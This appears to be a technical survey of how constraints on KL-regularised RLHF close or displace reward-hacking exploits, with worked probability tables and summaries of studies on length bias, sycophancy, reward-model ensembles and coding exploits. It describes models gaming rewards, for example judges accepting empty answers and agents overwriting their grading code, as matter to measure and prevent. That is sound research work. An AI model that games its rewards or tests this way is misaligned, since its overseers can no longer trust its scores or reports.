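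On harder problems, the gains can disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Accuracy was 10.0%, the same as with standard sampling, and always choosing the most likely next token gave 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler builds answers in blocks and compares partial answers of similar length. This probably weakens the penalty on length but not the advantage of repeated text.

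*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a method by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues that samples from p^α multiplied by an external reward factor. The paper notes that the method depends on a reliable verifier.

### Does a lower temperature reduce diversity?

*Pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, is a common measure of diversity in problem solving. Karan and Du found that power sampling had higher pass@k than reinforcement learning and matched the reference model at large k. That may be because the sampler does not fully reach its target distribution. In the models that Talwar and colleagues trained to match p^α directly, pass@k generally fell as α rose. With mild sharpening (α = 1.5), however, pass@k at large k was higher than for the original model, perhaps because some correct solutions were too rare to appear in the original model's samples.

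Pass@k can also stay high while a wrong answer becomes the most common. Yang, Sun and Ma studied majority voting, which draws several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Correct solutions often follow many different paths, each of moderate probability, and sharpening can make a single likely path to a wrong answer overtake them all, just as the canned answer does. In one of their settings, sharpening raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong one fell from 13.2 percentage points to −7.2.

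Reweighting votes among eight stored solutions to match α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics fell from 34.1% with equal votes to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single solution. The differences in log-likelihood were so large that one solution probably had nearly all the weight in many of these votes.

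Their fix replaces log p(y) with the solution's likelihood rank among answers to the same problem, and stops increasing the weight above the 75th percentile. This is still an exponential tilt, but its statistic is bounded, so no single string can receive nearly all the weight, and the same multiplier has a similar effect on every problem. Worst-case accuracy recovered to 33.1%. The fix beat equal votes in five of the nine settings, by at most 1.5 points.

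Raising the temperature can help when a developer can sample many solutions to each problem. Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model at whole-output temperatures above 1 and drew 128 solutions per problem. On the hardest school mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct solution was 10% higher than after standard DPO, and 4% higher than with a raised per-token temperature. Standard DPO remained better on easy and medium problems. The higher whole-output temperatures also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy more closely.

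In tests, a per-token temperature of 1.4 produced many non-words, while a whole-output temperature of 2 produced far fewer. Most outputs made sense even at whole-output temperatures up to 11. The exact solution would produce much more nonsense, as the calculation with a trillion nonsense strings shows. The trained model probably avoided this because DPO learns from pairs of written answers, so training never pushed it to give nonsense the probability the formula requires.

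## Why can exploits that no constraint measures gain probability?

An exponential tilt multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on the statistics that the constraints measure. An honest answer and an exploit with the same statistics get the same factor, so they keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy p. When a constraint removes one exploit, that exploit's probability moves to the remaining outputs, including exploits that no constraint measures.

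### Outputs with the same scores keep their odds

Call the list of an output's constrained statistics its *score vector*. Under the tilt q, the probability of output y among all outputs with score vector s is

q(y | s) = p(y) · exp(λ₁s₁ + … + λ_k s_k) / Σ p(y′) · exp(λ₁s₁ + … + λ_k s_k) = p(y) / Σ p(y′) = p(y | s)

where the sums run over the outputs y′ with score vector s. The normaliser cancels, and so does the exponential factor, because it is the same in every term. No choice of multipliers changes the distribution within such a group.

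Let e(s) be the share of exploits among p's outputs with score vector s, and let q(s) be the total probability that the tilt gives to that group. The overall share of exploits under the tilt is

Σ q(s) · e(s)

The reference policy fixes every e(s), and the multipliers change only q(s). A constraint can therefore reduce exploitation only by moving probability to score vectors where exploits make up a smaller share.

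Changing the odds within a group would also add divergence without helping to meet the constraints. The KL divergence from p equals the divergence between the distributions of score vectors plus the average divergence within groups. Constraints on average scores depend only on the distribution of score vectors, so the closest distribution that meets them has zero divergence within groups. The same holds for any other requirement on the scores, such as a cap on their variance.

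In statistics, the tilts of p form an *exponential family*, and the score vector is its *sufficient statistic*, which means that once we know an output's scores, we can learn nothing more about the multipliers from the output itself. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that the RLHF solution belongs to this family. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that tilting again with a weighted sum of the same scores doesn't help, because it only shifts the multipliers. A new score can also fail to add information. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, both scores are weighted sums of the same features, so a third score of that kind could not separate two answers with identical features.

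Wang and colleagues say such groups result from compressing many human values into one number, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same reward. They expect optimisation to favour these blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there. An exact tilt would not favour the fabricated proof over the valid one, but real training might if fabrication is easier to learn.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in how language models respond to hints. They added sentences such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and sampled three small reasoning models hundreds of times per question. The hint raised the odds of the suggested answer and left the odds among the other answers roughly unchanged. A tilt on the suggested answer alone removed 95% to 99% of the KL divergence between the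 answer distributions with and without the hint.

Training that rewards agreement with hints could produce this pattern, but trained networks only approximate the exact solution. In a small synthetic experiment by Guo and colleagues, rewarding agreement on prompts with hints also changed the answers to prompts without hints, which an exact tilt would not have done.

With many prompts, the result applies to each prompt separately. Each prompt has its own normaliser, so the share of exploits at a given score can still change in data pooled across prompts.

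### What happens when a constraint removes one of two exploits?

Suppose two exploits earn 2 points each. Exploit A is much longer than the other answers, while exploit B has a normal length, so a length constraint does not penalize it. The developer wants a mean reward of 1 and then adds a length limit strict enough to eliminate A.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Reward target alone | A removed, same multiplier | A removed, target restored |
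|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0 | 90% | 38.5% | 54.2% | 31.3% |
| Good answer | 1 | 8% | 23.0% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Exploit A | 2 | 1.5% | 28.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploit B | 2 | 0.5% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 31.3% |
| Mean reward | | 0.12 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 1.54 |

With the reward target alone, A is three times as likely as B, as it was under p. After the length limit removes A, B becomes more than three times as likely as before, for two reasons.

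One reason is renormalisation. Without A's 28.9% of the probability, the probabilities of the other outputs must grow by a factor of 1/0.711, or 1.41, to sum to one. This factor is the same for poor answers, good answers and B, and it raises B's probability by 3.9 percentage points.

The other cause is a larger reward multiplier, which adds another 17.8 points to B's share. Without A, mean reward falls to 0.59, and restoring it to 1 requires raising the multiplier from 1.90 to 2.60. This increase doubles an answer's odds for each point of reward, so relative to poor answers, good answers' odds double and B's quadruple.

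If the constraint only returns A to its reference share of 1.5% instead of eliminating it, B still reaches 30.1% at the same reward target.

### When does the reward multiplier rise?

In RLHF with a fixed β, only renormalisation occurs. The multiplier rises if the developer lowers β until the reward, or a win rate that depends on it, returns to its old level. Keeping the KL divergence at 1.05 nats gives an intermediate result, in which B has a probability of 21.9%, good answers have 36.2%, and the mean reward is 0.80.

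Some training code raises the multiplier automatically. As Lamparth and colleagues note, many implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation, which can shrink when a bias is removed. Dividing by a smaller number has the same effect as lowering β. They recommend rescaling the corrected reward to its original size before comparing policies, to tell whether the correction has moved probability towards another bias or only changed the strength of optimisation.

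Renormalisation raises B because one answer cannot be both A and B. Exploits that can occur together, such as padding and flattery, need not compete in this way. Lamparth and colleagues work out a case with normally distributed features. Suppose a reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of length, and length has correlation ρ with confidence. Removing the length term at fixed β changes mean confidence by

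−ρ · a/β

standard deviations. If longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length reduces confidence. If they tend to hedge more, confidence rises.

With no correlation, confidence does not change at fixed β, but restoring the reward target still raises confidence, as it raised the number of exclamation marks in the earlier length example.

### How can removing an exploit increase exploitation overall?

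In the two-exploit example, the total share of exploits fell from 38.5% to 31.3%. That share can rise instead if the removed exploit earns more reward per output than the one that replaces it. Suppose A earns 4 points instead of 2, and A and B each make up 1% of p's outputs.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Reward target alone | A removed, target restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0 | 90% | 63.4% | 35.2% |
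| Good answer | 1 | 8% | 13.0% | 29.7% |
| Exploit A | 4 | 1% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Exploit B | 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 35.2% |
| All exploits | | 2% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.48 | 1.31 |

A supplied about 0.80 of the mean reward of 1 but made up only a fifth of the outputs. After A is removed, B replaces 0.63 of that 0.80 and good answers replace the other 0.17. B earns only half as much per output as A, so replacing A's reward takes many more copies of B.

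Almost all of this increase comes from the higher multiplier. If the developer removes A and keeps the old multiplier, B rises only from 3.7% to 4.7%, and mean reward falls to 0.26. At that multiplier, the constraint cuts exploitation by four fifths but also removes most of the reward gained in training.

### When does a tighter constraint raise an exploit's share?

An exploit's *indicator* is a statistic that equals 1 for outputs that use the exploit and 0 for others. Its mean is the exploit's probability, so the earlier regression formula for unconstrained quantities applies to it.

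Suppose we slightly tighten a cap on a statistic g, such as length. If the reward multiplier stays fixed, an exploit gains probability when its average g is below the average for all current outputs. If we hold mean reward fixed instead, the exploit gains probability when its average g is below the value predicted from its reward. The prediction comes from a linear regression of g on reward over the current outputs.

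In the first two-exploit example, let g be 1 for A and 0 for every other answer. Before the length limit, g has a mean of 0.29, and its regression on reward has a slope of 0.375 per point. The regression predicts a g of 0.66 for an answer with 2 points of reward, but B's g is 0. Reducing A's probability by one percentage point at fixed mean reward raises B's probability by 0.66 percentage points and that of good answers by 0.68, and lowers that of poor answers by 0.34. With the multiplier fixed instead, B's probability would rise by only 0.14 percentage points.

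In the second example, reducing A by one point raises B by 1.12 points, so total exploitation starts to grow as soon as the constraint binds. These rates apply to small changes. When A is removed entirely, B gains an average of 1.58 points for each point A loses.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a reward tilt of any size makes a kind of output more common, such as sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). This happens when the average of exp(λr) over p's outputs of that kind is higher than the average over the rest of p's outputs. For small λ, the condition reduces to comparing the mean rewards of the two groups.

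The two comparisons can disagree because exponential weighting strongly favors high rewards, even rare ones. Suppose 99% of an exploit's outputs earn 0 points and 1% earn 10, while all other outputs earn 1. The exploit's mean reward is 0.1, so a weak tilt makes it less likely. Once λ exceeds about 0.39, the outputs that earn 10 gain enough weight to raise the exploit's total probability above its value under p.

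Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler comparison on factual questions in which users suggest or defend a wrong answer. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each question. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on about 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the condition predicts.

The smallest correction that stops RLHF from increasing agreement subtracts a penalty from agreeing responses and leaves the reward multiplier unchanged. If RLHF raised agreement from 20% to 50% on a prompt, the correction would bring it back to 20%. Every response that doesn't agree would become 1.6 times as likely as before the correction, including any that exploit the reward model in a different way.

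The same comparison with the average helps explain which exploit spreads first in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model to answer mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted empty answers such as a lone "{". The researchers first taught the model to produce 14 such patterns at known low rates. In all 12 main runs where an exploit spread, the first to spread had the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance rate. Acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs.

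A second score also identified all 12. It is the exploit's frequency times the difference between its acceptance rate and the average rate for all answers, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The frequency times this difference equals the covariance between the exploit's indicator and the reward, which determines the first-order change in the exploit's probability under a tilt.

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the exploit that had spread first. A different exploit then spread, only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had. They trained without a KL penalty, and usually one exploit displaced the others. A tilt would have kept a mixture of exploits, so their results support the prediction of which exploit gains probability first, but not the shares in the tables.

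### What if a constraint partly measures an exploit?

Many exploits differ slightly from honest answers on a constrained statistic. Suppose B in the first two-exploit example is also slightly padded, so that excess length is 1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for poor and good answers. The table shows the effect of capping mean excess length while holding mean reward at 1.

| Cap on mean excess length | Exploit A | Exploit B | Good answer | KL divergence (nats) |
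|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean is 0.30) | 28.9% | 9.6% | 23.0% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 23.9% | 37.0% | 1.28 |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 1.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 1.65 |

A loose cap mostly reduces A, and B replaces much of the lost reward. Once A is almost gone, tightening the cap further has to reduce B. The length factor for B, exp(−0.1μ), where μ is the weight on length, falls from 0.78 at a cap of 0.10 (μ = 2.5) to 0.16 at a cap of 0.02 (μ = 18). A developer who tested only the first two caps would conclude that length limits increase B.

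An exploit can gain probability even if it is longer than the average answer. Before any cap, the regression predicts an excess length of 0.69 for an answer with 2 points. A very rare exploit with 2 points and an excess length of 0.5 is above the average of 0.30 but below this prediction. A slightly tighter cap would make it rarer if the reward multiplier were held fixed, but more common if the mean reward were held fixed.

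Imperfect detectors create a similar problem, because an exploit that the detector misses gets the same score as an honest answer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the outputs that use each exploit in the first example, and the developer removes everything it flags. At the old multiplier, exploits fall from 38.5% of outputs to 5.9%. Increasing the multiplier to restore the mean reward raises them to 25.7%, and the detector misses all of these. The divergence rises to 1.80 nats.

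### Honest answers gain too

Renormalisation and a higher multiplier also raise the probability of honest answers whose reward is above the current average. In the first example, removing A raises the share of good answers from 23.0% to 37.4% and lowers total exploitation. If A and B are equally bad, the constraint is clearly worthwhile in that example, even though B's probability triples.

The benefit of removing A shrinks as the developer sets a higher reward target. At a target of 1.5, total exploitation falls only from 65.5% to 60.2%. Good answers rise from 19.0% to 29.6%, while B rises from 16.4% to 60.2%. A good answer earns 1 point and B earns 2, so every increase in the multiplier makes B more likely relative to a good answer.

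The effect on average quality also depends on how harmful each exploit is. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a poor answer 0. If A is harmless padding worth 0 and B is a convincing falsehood, then at the original target of 1, removing A lowers average quality when B is worth less than about −0.66. In the second example, where total exploitation rises, average quality still improves if both exploits are worth 0, but it falls if both are worth less than about −1.44.

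The outcome is much better if the reference policy already writes honest answers that score as highly as B. Suppose 2% of p's outputs are excellent answers of normal length that earn 2 points, and poor answers make up 88% instead of 90%. At a target of 1, removing A lowers total exploitation from 20.6% to 7.9% and raises the share of excellent answers from 20.6% to 31.5%. B still rises from 5.2% to 7.9%, but excellent answers remain four times as common as B at every multiplier, because the two earn the same reward and so keep their ratio under p.

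The same constraint and reward model can therefore work well for one reference policy and badly for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result for corrections that remove one bias from a reward. They construct four reference policies for which the correction gets identical scores on a fixed test set, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. After optimisation, two of the policies improve, though one of them also moves to another bias. A third moves to another bias without improving, and the fourth gets worse.

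## What happens in experiments when constraints are added to an imperfect reward?

When a constraint targets one exploit, *closure* means that total exploitation falls, and *displacement* means that another exploit becomes more common. Both can happen at once, as in the first two-exploit example, where exploit B's share tripled while total exploitation fell. We can use a measure of true quality to check whether a constraint helped overall, but we need separate counts of each exploit, before and after, to see where the probability went. Few of the experiments below include such counts, and many use a stronger reward model to measure quality.

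### Holding each reward at the point where it stops helping

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with several constraints in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two rewards compared the model's line with the one in the original conversation. One, METEOR, measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other, the intent score, is 1 if a classifier puts the two lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

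The researchers first trained on each reward alone, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with no KL penalty. Both times, a separate evaluation score peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the reward's value at that peak its *proxy point*.

The proxy points depend on each other. When Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs, its highest point lay at a different pair of rewards from the two separate peaks. One possible reason is that both rewards encourage the same flaw. Suppose that raising the rewards by a and b changes quality by

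a + b − (a² + b²)/2 − ab/2

Raising a alone improves quality most at a = 1, where the gain is 0.5. Raising both rewards to 1 also gives a gain of 0.5, but raising both to only 2/3 gives a gain of 0.67.

The most successful training method, ξ-PPO, minimises KL divergence from the original model while holding each average reward exactly at its proxy point. The exact solution is an exponential tilt with one multiplier for each reward, and either multiplier can turn negative if its reward overshoots. A second version, μ-PPO, used floors instead, so rewards could rise past their targets. The intent score did, which may be why μ-PPO performed slightly worse.

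Over five runs each, both versions scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and fixed reward weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers used ten runs to tune those weights and ten to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO was also more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. A version that maximised both rewards under caps did worse, probably because its multipliers oscillated.

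The targets had to be accurate. With targets 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With targets 10% too high, the KL term had no effect and training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Each reward has a weight t between −1 and 1, and the KL term has weight 2 − t₁ − t₂, so if the targets are out of reach, both reward weights approach 1 and the KL term's weight approaches 0. The multiplier in the tilt is the reward's weight divided by the KL weight, so it is 0.5 when both rewards have weight 0.5, and 4.5 when both have weight 0.9.

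The method therefore needs a better measure of quality than the rewards, at least while the developer looks for the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that searches for the targets during a single training run, but it still needs the evaluation score at regular intervals. That score averaged three measures of overlap with the original line and three of diversity and length. The researchers chose it because it falls when the rewards rise too high, and they say it does not directly model human preferences.

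Stopping both rewards in time avoided a loss on this score. The experiment did not count any particular exploit, so it does not show whether the constraints closed exploits or displaced them. It could also have missed flaws that leave word overlap and diversity unchanged, such as a fluent reply that contradicts something said earlier in the conversation.

### The same method with a learned reward model

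Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, re-ran ξ-PPO on Alpaca-7B with a single learned reward model instead of the two scores, so there was only one constraint. An eight-billion-parameter "gold" model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the data for three smaller reward models (774 million to 2.7 billion parameters) and then scored the results. The researchers used trial runs to find where the gold score began to fall, and set the target at the most conservative of these points.

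Training held the measured reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. In the exact problem, a target determines one multiplier and therefore one distribution, so the gold score could not change while the target stayed fixed. The trained model was moving among the many policies that have the same average reward, and the length of its answers varied unpredictably. This problem comes from the training rather than the tilt, but it means that quality can change even when the measured reward is steady.

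The researchers' own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), keeps the policy close to the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model gets a second output, which predicts the next token in its training data. If the policy writes a token that this output gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, training treats the answer from that point on as worse than any real answer. In the ideal case, this removes every answer containing such a token and ranks the rest by reward.

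The reward model was less reliable on answers containing unfamiliar tokens. In one training run, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving answers with only familiar tokens, but on 58.1% of those involving answers with unfamiliar tokens. In two repeat runs, the gaps were 9 and 16 percentage points.

With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training for all three reward models, while with most of the other methods it eventually fell. Dai and colleagues also tested three methods with a seven-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o as the judge. They left ξ-PPO out of this test. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

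| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO's answers also stayed at a moderate length without a length penalty, while ordinary PPO's approached the maximum. The filter therefore seems to have reduced an exploit it did not target, which is evidence of closure. However, an exploit made of familiar tokens would pass the filter, and if the gold model overrated it too, it would appear as an improvement in the gold score.

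### Do several reward models work better than one?

An ensemble of reward models that all score the same answer is a natural test of adding many overlapping scores. Averaging k models tilts the distribution by a factor exp(r_i(y)/(kβ)) for each model, so every score has the same multiplier, 1/(kβ).

An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The study combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

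Suppose some of the five models score an exploit 5 points too high, but all five score honest answers correctly. The table shows how much the tilt under each rule raises the exploit's odds relative to an equally good honest answer when β = 1.

| Rule | One model overrates it | Four models overrate it | All five overrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 times | 55 times | 148 times |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.37 times | 7.4 times | 148 times |
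| Lowest score | 1 time | 1 time | 148 times |

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard and, in some experiments, flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with the lowest-score and variance rules. With the mean, which one badly wrong model can still distort, it eventually fell when the labels were noisy.

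Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The lowest-score and variance rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results show that the added constraints prevent exploitation of errors that only some of the models make. A large shift to a new exploit would probably have lowered the gold score, but Coste and colleagues measured overall quality and didn't count exploits, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. Any bias in the gold model would also have passed into the labels and counted as quality.

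### Errors that every reward model shares

No rule in the table helps when all five models overrate the same answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found such errors in practice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises that work as showing that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but that the language model could still exploit some errors shared by every member. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning from human preferences than when they differed only in the seed used at that stage, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

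A bias toward long answers seems to be one of these shared errors. Dai and colleagues trained against four reward models that differed only in their seed. Under the variance rule, answers approached the maximum length, as they did with a single reward model. The lowest-score rule produced shorter answers.

Correlation limits how much an extra model can help. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

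σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

This is the variance we would get from J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

Choosing the top-scoring of many answers magnifies the remaining error. If the mean's errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean overstates the quality of the top-scoring of K answers by at most √(2v · log K) on average. This bound leaves out errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally, since they do not change which answer is chosen. For 32 answers and judges with an error variance of 1, the limit is 2.6 points with one judge, 2.2 with those four and 1.3 with four independent judges.

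Afrin and Shihab also measured how an ensemble of judges affects correctness. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Compared with using a typical single judge, averaging the five scores reduced the overstatement and raised the share of problems where the chosen solution was correct by 2.8 percentage points. That share was still only 10%, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. None of the five other ways of combining or selecting judges clearly beat the plain mean.

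The added constraints removed some of the errors but not all of them. This result is more reliable than one based on a gold score because it was checked against an answer key. The test involved no further training, so it could not show whether a model would learn to produce the remaining errors.

An ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose every judge gives 2 extra points to answers full of jargon. The scores, and the agreement between judges, would be the same if those answers really were 2 points better, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

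A stronger judge provides such evidence, but it also makes mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that if those mistakes are unrelated to the ensemble's, they cannot be distinguished from an error that the ensemble's members share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve the problem. But when they compared two judges from different model families, the judges' scores on open-ended prompts had a rank correlation of −0.21, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

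*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favourable result about ensembles. If the combined reward is close to the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, gains in the combined reward carry over to true quality. Averaging brings the combined reward closer to the true reward by cancelling differences between training runs, but it does not correct a bias that every run learns from the same data.

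### Lowering the scores of answers that win

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for overrated answers directly. At each step, the method samples several answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary one, while a second term keeps the model's predictions consistent with human comparisons. If the comparisons clearly support that answer, its score stays high.

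The method searches again after each adjustment, so it can also catch an exploit that replaces an earlier one. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen with the adjusted reward model won 39.2% of comparisons with human-written ones, up from 32.0% with the original model. Reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward also produced good summaries without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the training data.

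These gains are consistent with closure, but a win rate combines every strength and weakness of a summary into one number. It cannot show which exploits disappeared or whether any became more common.

### Measuring other features when one is penalised

In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence rose as answers became shorter, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell. Confidence also became less informative about correctness, with the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Sycophancy, which they measured by how often the model changed its answer under pressure from the user, did not change significantly.

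This is displacement from length to confidence, and it happened at a fixed β, without a higher reward multiplier. The fall in accuracy could have a separate cause, since shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment compared averages for only a few chosen features, so it could have missed changes in other features, or changes that didn't affect the averages.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts that curve from the reward. On general instructions, with answers to different prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring short answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. On school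 mathematics, all five ended up favouring long answers, and using one of them to choose the best answer became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

Here the correction did not remove the original bias, and in some cases reversed or strengthened it. The re-test did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so it cannot show whether the correction also shifted reward to other features.

In the mathematics experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit spread once the judge rejected the first, which is a more direct example of displacement. But they had taught the model the alternative exploits beforehand, so their result does not show how often such alternatives are available in ordinary training.

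### Capping a learned measure of exploitation

Some recent methods train a model to recognise exploits and use its output as a new statistic. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the reward alone is not enough, because the method's detector classified a growing share of outputs during training as high in reward but low in quality. The share reached 26% in a test of sycophancy, 40% for length bias and 42% for cheating on code.

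The highest-scoring outputs included 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits in the sycophancy test, 10 and 109 in the length test, and 2 and 303 in the code test. A reward threshold could not separate the genuine answers from the exploits, but a direction in the reward model's internal activations did. A constraint on that direction could therefore distinguish between two answers with the same reward.

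*IR³* (2026) turns this idea into an average constraint. It splits a learned reward into a "clean" part and a "hacking" part, then caps the average of the hacking part, typically at 10% to 20% of its original level. It adjusts the multiplier during training, as Safe RLHF does. If the split wrongly assigns an exploit to the clean part, the exploit keeps its reward and doesn't show up in the capped average.

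The three tests in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* measured how common each exploit became. Because the tests covered different tasks, their results cannot show whether suppressing one exploit would increase another.

### Coding and reasoning tasks

It is easier to tell whether a constraint has stopped reward hacking when a program can check whether the model really solved the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already seen examples of cheating, and subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each detected hack. The true reward, which counts only real solutions, recovered and kept improving.

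A rise in the true reward is good evidence that the penalty closed the exploit, because switching to another exploit would raise only the measured reward. The model could still have partly switched to other exploits while it improved. The penalty also depended on detecting the hack.

Another remedy, adding instructions to the prompt, made training collapse. Strict instructions drove the true reward to zero, and milder ones left it near 40%. Removing the examples of cheating before reinforcement learning worked best, with hacking staying near zero throughout and the true reward reaching about 0.78. This remedy changes the reference policy instead of adding a constraint.

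*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a more careful test for programming. It measures the hack rate when the model can overwrite the program that grades its work, and the share of problems solved when it cannot. A model that stopped hacking only because it lost access to the exploit will still show a high hack rate, and one that has become worse at programming will solve fewer problems. But the test counts only this exploit, so a model that switched to another would appear to have improved, unless the switch also lowered the share of problems it solved.

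Developers can also make an exploit impossible instead of penalising it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested AI agents that use software tools before and after such changes to their environment. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single change was protecting the evaluation code, which reduced exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

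This is closure, at least for exploits that the benchmark recognises. The figures are changes in the total rate, so they include attempts that moved from a blocked route to an open one, but they don't show how many moved. The benchmark also compares the same models in two environments, and models trained for a long time in the protected one might learn exploits that were too rare to appear in the test.

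*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training the language model of that name, describes a way to search for such exploits before training. The developers first removed leaked solutions from their programming environments and restricted network access. They then ran a dedicated "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated the process until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

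This procedure looks for displacement directly, because each new search runs after the previous exploits are gone. Its weakness is that training usually involves many more attempts than the search. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt by the hack agent or the model in training. A search of 300 attempts would miss it 74% of the time, but 100,000 attempts during training would produce it about 100 times, even before reward made it more common.

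## Which constraints close an exploit and do not just move it?

A developer can cap an exploit only after finding it. Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy p, or requiring less reward, also works against exploits that nobody has found.

### Adding a statistic for each exploit

To cap exploits as they appear, the developer solves for the tilt, samples outputs from it, and writes a detector for any exploit that turns up. The developer then adds the detector's score as a new statistic with its own cap, solves for all the multipliers again starting from p, and repeats the process.

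Suppose 90% of p's answers are poor and earn 0 points, 8% are good and earn 1, and 2% are exploits and earn 2. There are infinitely many kinds of exploit: the most common makes up 1% of p's answers, the next 0.5%, and each one after that half as much as the one before. Each round removes the most common remaining kind and restores the mean reward to 1.

| Kinds removed | Exploits left under p | Reward multiplier | Exploits under the tilt | KL divergence (nats) |
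|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.90 | 38.5% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.25 | 35.2% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.94 | 27.1% | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 3.64 | 18.6% | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 5.37 | 4.7% | 2.43 |

Each round halves the share of exploits left under p, but their share under the tilted distribution falls more slowly because the multiplier rises to make up for the lost reward.

The search for exploits has to use outputs from the latest tilted policy, because after ten rounds the most common remaining exploit appears about once in 100,000 outputs of p but once in 42 outputs of that policy.

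### When does the search end?

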